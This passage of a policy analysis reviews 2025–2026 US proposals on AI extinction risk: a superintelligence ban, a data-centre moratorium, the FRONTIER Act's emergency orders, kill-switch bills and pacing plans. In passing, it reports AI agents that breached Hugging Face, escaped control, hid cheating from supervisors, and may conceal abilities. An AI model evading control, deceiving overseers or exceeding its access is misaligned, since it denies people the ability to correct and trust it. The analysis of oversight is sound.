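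The two letters of 2023 asked for less. The pause letter called for a six-month halt, and the extinction statement proposed no remedy. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition with no end date. It also reverses the burden of proof, because development would stay illegal until its supporters could show that it is safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures.

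The supporters also differed from those of the extinction statement, which the heads of three leading AI companies had signed. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, alongside Hinton and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and evangelical leaders, but lists no head of a leading AI company. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

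A legislator would still have to choose a definition of superintelligence. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's introduction refers to "essentially all" of them. A system that outperforms all humans at three-quarters of cognitive tasks would meet only Hardin's definition. The legislator would also have to decide who judges whether scientists agree and whether the public approves, which the signatories did not specify.

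### The data-centre moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its findings quote the statement, the pause letter of 2023, and Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out". Hinton's estimate is the only one of the ten opening examples that is explicitly about extinction, and most of the others concern jobs.

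The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, to ensure that they don't threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, and keep new data centres from raising electricity bills. The moratorium would continue until all the conditions were met, even if AI became perfectly safe.

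The sponsors' summary of the bill, *Section by Section* (2026), describes a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from "existential risks". The bill itself does not use that phrase. It requires countries receiving the chips to have laws "comparable" to the ones it demands of Congress. The ban is the sponsors' answer to the race argument. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet". The ban would slow countries that depend on American chips, but not a country that can make enough of its own.

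Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsored the House version of the AI data center moratorium bill, spoke of "existential harm" to society and gave surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills as examples. Combining these concerns may attract support, since British research found that environmental damage motivates people to act far more than extinction does. But the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

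The moratorium is an indirect measure against extinction. It would limit the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

### Voluntary reviews and a forced withdrawal

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Lawfare, the order allows companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

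Six months earlier, Trump had argued that companies needed freedom from regulation to win the race, but his administration was now prepared to hold back the country's leading models. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, however, and withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop its developer from running it. Like the EU's power to remove a model from the market, these measures are better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control.

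### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum.

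The sponsors developed the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The text as introduced does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It uses a definition of catastrophic risk close to the one in SB 53.

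| Part of the definition | What it covers | Bearing on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | "Foreseeable and material" | A company could argue that extinction is neither |
| Developer's conduct | Developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model | Includes models that never leave the company |
| Threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Extinction meets it, but there is no higher tier |
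| Cause | A single incident | Leaves out a gradual loss of control |
| Weapons | Help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | Covers misuse |
| Unsupervised acts | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Covers some forms of loss of control |
| Evasion | A model evades its developer's or user's control | Covers loss of control directly |
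| Exclusions | Information that people can already get elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm in which the model played no material part | Leaves out a lawful military system |

Duties increase with a developer's size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
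| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

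The auditor checks each year whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Later regulations would determine when a company must correct a failing.

Each upper tier requires revenue as well as spending, which leaves a gap that matters for extinction. A start-up could spend $12 billion trying to build superintelligence, sell nothing, and stay in the lowest tier, where it would need no framework, auditor or verifier. Officials could not close the gap by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them. Nor could they lower the threshold for computing power, even though better methods may allow dangerous models to be trained with less of it.

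The bill's incident-reporting rules are better suited to extinction risk than California's. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

### Emergency orders and state laws

The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither California nor New York gives an official that power, and the EU's powers over unreleased models are in doubt.

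Suppose a verifier concludes on 1 March that a model is evading its developer's controls and could soon cause a catastrophe. The verifier has 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could issue a provisional order on 4 March, without warning if the danger is too close to give any. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. If it requests one on 14 March, the Secretary must decide by 13 April. The provisional order lapses on 18 April, so the Secretary has five days after that deadline to replace it with a final order. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

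This could stop a dangerous model before anyone dies, but only if the Secretary recognises the danger and chooses to act. The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is also hard to apply to loss of control, because a model that hides its abilities may not seem to meet it until it is too late to stop the model.

The emergency power would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could use export controls for that purpose, as it arguably did in June, only if it relied on another ground.

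In exchange, states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. This preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft did, but it has no expiry date. States could arguably still require a shutdown switch or forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, since the preempted subjects include neither. Unlike the ban on state laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, which included no federal substitute, the FRONTIER Act would replace state laws with stronger federal duties, provided that federal officials enforced them. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue over violations of the reporting and verification rules.

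### The July incident and the employees' letter

The bill was introduced in the same week that OpenAI disclosed that its agent had breached Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI called "unprecedented". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to carry out such an order, which the FRONTIER Act does not require.

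On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. This was a milder request than the prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement, because a government could acquire the means to slow development without committing to use them. The employees wanted a way for companies to slow down together, which an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could not provide. The Secretary of Commerce could use such an order to stop one American company, but its competitors abroad would continue.

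## September to December 2026: Congress argues over extinction

### Amodei's essay and the president's reply

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of AI. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he wanted this because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. That much damage would be hundreds of times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but far short of extinction.

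Sam Altman agreed the same weekend. In 2023 he had told the Senate that a six-month pause was the wrong approach. Now he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

President Trump responded on Monday in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. That day Trump also phoned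 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and promised the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His AI adviser David Sacks answered that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the alarm. But when Amodei published a more detailed plan in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The same rules can hardly bankrupt a company and entrench it. If Trump is right that the rules would be ruinous, the executives' support for them is some evidence that they believe their own warnings.

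Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Yet in June officials had to resort to export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Republicans and the "hoax"

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes his advice to the companies: "If they want to slow it down, they should." He ruled out a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge over China. His advice does not address the executives' reason for involving governments. Amodei and Hassabis had both said they would slow down if others did too, and a company cannot arrange that by regulating itself.

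Some Republicans would not go as far as Trump. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law. Josh Hawley said the administration was already testing models informally and that his bill with Richard Blumenthal would ensure the tests continued. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke at a conference on AI legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders also attended. But Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that Tuesday, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal close to a vote.

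On Wednesday 16 September, twenty organisations sent a letter to the Senate's leaders. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the text. It describes the risks from the most advanced AI as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". The signatories asked for three things:

- binding safety standards that the government sets and enforces, instead of the companies;
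- compulsory independent evaluation of models, before companies use them internally as well as before release;
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

The groups behind the letter included the Future of Life Institute, along with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which work mainly on other subjects. They said child safety rules for chatbots also deserved attention. Critics in 2023 had feared that talk of extinction would push such concerns aside, but these groups raised both in one letter.

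### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

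The sponsors argued more from recent events than from philosophy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped control and hacked other companies, and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" of systems it could not make safe, and similar promises from OpenAI and Anthropic. The sponsors presented their bill as a way to make the companies keep these promises.

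When they introduced the bill on 23 September, Sanders said AI was "an existential threat to humanity". He told reporters he feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and also worried about democracy and the financial system.

The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The sponsors seem to have tightened the wording in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. The table compares the summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) with the account of the introduced bill in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

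| Test | Summary, 3 September | Bill as introduced, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks |
| Danger | Can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The danger test comes closer to covering extinction than anything in the European, Californian or New York laws, because a binding definition includes the destruction of humanity. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also mentions existential risk to humanity, but only as something for officials to study.

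The bill also bans systems that have not reached superintelligence but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" it. There are six on the list. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
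- deceive people;
- modify its own functions.

One such trait is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use a system that had it, even inside a company.

A separate pause would begin at once for systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU presumes systemic risk at that level, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and would work with the State Department towards an international ban.

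People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Much would depend on the president, who would appoint the department's head. A president who thought the danger was a hoax could fill the posts quickly, approve weak rules and end the pause. Only Congress could repeal the ban on superintelligence and its precursors, but someone would still have to enforce it.

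### Whether the bill would outlaw today's models

In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason argues that it would. The argument depends mainly on the precursor traits, and today's models do seem to have several of them.

| Trait | Evidence from current models | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, and does much of the research work there | Very probably |
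| Hacks into computers despite restrictions | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Yes |
| Deceives people | The same agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors | Yes |
| Helps to design weapons | In 2025 several companies' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Possibly |
| Modifies its own functions | An agent can rewrite the software around it, which may or may not count | Unclear |

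The evidence on research is the most detailed. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's own figure that by August, AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

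Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. *Reason* points out that "automate" has no such qualifier, so automating a quarter of the work might be enough.

Criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is normally reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway, and AI companies would struggle to deny that they knew. In a filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes from METR's Anthropic study that the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR, but not on that study.

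The performance test is harder to apply. "Human" could mean an average adult or the best expert in each field. If a model beat the average adult on 80 of a regulator's 100 cognitive tasks but the leading expert on only 30, it would be a superintelligence only by the first standard. The choice of tasks matters as much, since a list full of programming and mathematics would give a different result from one that included managing a school.

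Nobody can test directly whether a system could destroy humanity, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities such as hacking, deception and help with weapons. The list of precursors makes sense for that purpose. But these abilities are stronger evidence of danger when a system has several of them, and the bill treats each one alone as a crime. Many ordinary systems can deceive somebody, including any poker program that bluffs.

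The sponsors have not denied that the bill covers existing models. When they announced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which they regard as the reason for the law. In Roll Call, Casar responded to the charge of overreach by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He also objected to letting companies choose their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

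That answers the claim that the bill would end AI development, but not Reason's narrower point. Unlike the pause, which is temporary and has a threshold, the ban on precursors is permanent, and read literally it would make it a crime to possess the leading models on the day the bill became law. The sponsors could say that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the department would not exist yet. Some of these capabilities are also hard to separate from useful ones, since a model that can write good software can also speed up AI research.

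By November Casar was promoting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said on a podcast that the bill would be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

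### People who share the aim but oppose the ban

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Scholz thought that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". A safety researcher at OpenAI also signed.

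The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the twenty organisations behind the letter to the Senate, did not. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was needed. He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote the fullest objection from someone who wants regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supports a new AI agency and is open to a pause, even one lasting several years. But he calls a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad, and says imposing it in one country is "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and focus too much on hypothetical dangers and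 too little on current ones.

Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, companies could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build anything more intelligent, general and autonomous only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that it would stay under control. Marcus thinks this would give companies a standard to work towards, whereas the Sanders-Casar ban could end only with another act of Congress.

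In practice the two approaches may differ less than he suggests. Nobody yet knows how to show with high assurance that a superintelligence would be safe, so Aguirre's rule would probably also stop companies from building one for years. Its advantage is that an official could lift the restriction when the evidence changed, but the official could also lift it under political pressure.

### Two kinds of kill switch

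John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who in 2023 asked witnesses to imagine AI developers killing everyone, proposed one of the simplest measures. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that his bill would require a kill switch controlled by the companies, not the government. He planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. He said anything larger "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them.

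Under Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown.

A company knows its own systems better than an official does and can act faster, but it loses money every hour that a model is off, which gives it a motive to delay. An official has no such motive but might order a shutdown for reasons unrelated to safety. The Trump administration has a long-running dispute with Anthropic, and a government that can switch off a company's product has considerable power over that company. A right to challenge an order in court afterwards would reduce the danger of misuse without slowing the shutdown.

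Neither switch helps until somebody notices the problem. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. Kennedy's bill would not have shortened that time, and Homeland Security would presumably have found out after the company did. A kill switch therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor models and report incidents.

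### A duty of care, a leaked bill and a waiting period

The proposal with the most powerful sponsors was also the vaguest. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was drafting a bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based partly on two Senate aides. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests.

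A duty of care is a familiar idea in American law, and the final version of SB 1047 relied on one. Such a duty can cover dangers that nobody has listed. But the risks Cruz described were biological and nuclear, which would leave out loss of control. The power to block a model would also apply only to its release, which is too late if the system escapes during testing.

The preemption clause would put the bill at odds with the twenty organisations, which wanted states to keep the right to go further. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

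Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Firms that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act is stricter on both points. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

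The leak made Amodei's September essay look less sincere, because he had publicly asked for restraint while his company offered Congress a fairly mild law. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

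The waiting period is a response to AI that improves itself. If a new model has a hidden flaw and immediately begins work on its successor, it may pass the flaw on before anyone finds it. A delay gives testers time to look for such flaws. Unlike the Senate draft, Amodei's plan also covers training and internal use.

Casar and Amodei therefore both see much of the danger in the same practice, which Casar would ban and Amodei would slow down. The table sorts the proposals by type of legal treatment.

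| Proposal | Main form of legal treatment | Loss of control before release |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibits the activity; also gives officials power to intervene | Covered |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Prohibits recursive self-improvement | Covered in part |
| Kennedy's kill switch | Prohibits models without a switch; gives officials no power | Depends on the company |
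| Lieu and Moran's kill switch | Gives officials power to intervene | Covered if officials learn of it |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Gives officials power to intervene; adds a duty of care | Power applies only to release |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Gives officials power to intervene, through a court | Requires proof of imminent catastrophe |
| Amodei's November plan | Requires disclosure and testing; gives officials power to intervene | Covered |

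None of them would merely name the risk or order a study of it, which was all that Congress had done in 2022.

### The midterms and the Senate floor

Polls suggest that the public takes the danger more seriously than the president does. About two in three Americans said in a Politico poll that advanced AI posed at least a "moderate" risk of destroying humanity, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). In a Gallup poll, 70 percent opposed building AI data centres in their area.

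In the November midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" and told Congress to stand up to the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that he said technology companies were spending on campaigns and lobbying. The message is less clear than he suggested, because somebody may vote against a data centre over its noise, its water use or the price of electricity without thinking about superintelligence. People who believe that AI might destroy humanity may also choose a candidate for other reasons.

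Sanders has nevertheless decided to campaign on the issue. In *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, Curi (2026) describes his strategy as centred on human survival and a ban on superintelligence. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders said experts warn that the product "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026), and complained that Congress was letting companies develop it without basic safeguards. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry".

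Sanders's declaration of a national emergency had no legal effect, because only the president can declare one. But Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. He will have to start over, because unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The change of majority should affect the committees first. Cantwell, who wants independent testing and strong federal standards, is the obvious candidate to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. But Democrats do not agree on a plan. In September Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Lori Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what the party was doing, and Trahan said her bill should "just be the start".

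A Senate majority is also not enough to pass most laws, because 60 of the 100 senators normally have to agree before a bill can reach a final vote. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A bill on extreme risk will therefore need Republican votes, and the Republicans who have sponsored one so far have proposed tests, audits and kill switches rather than a ban.
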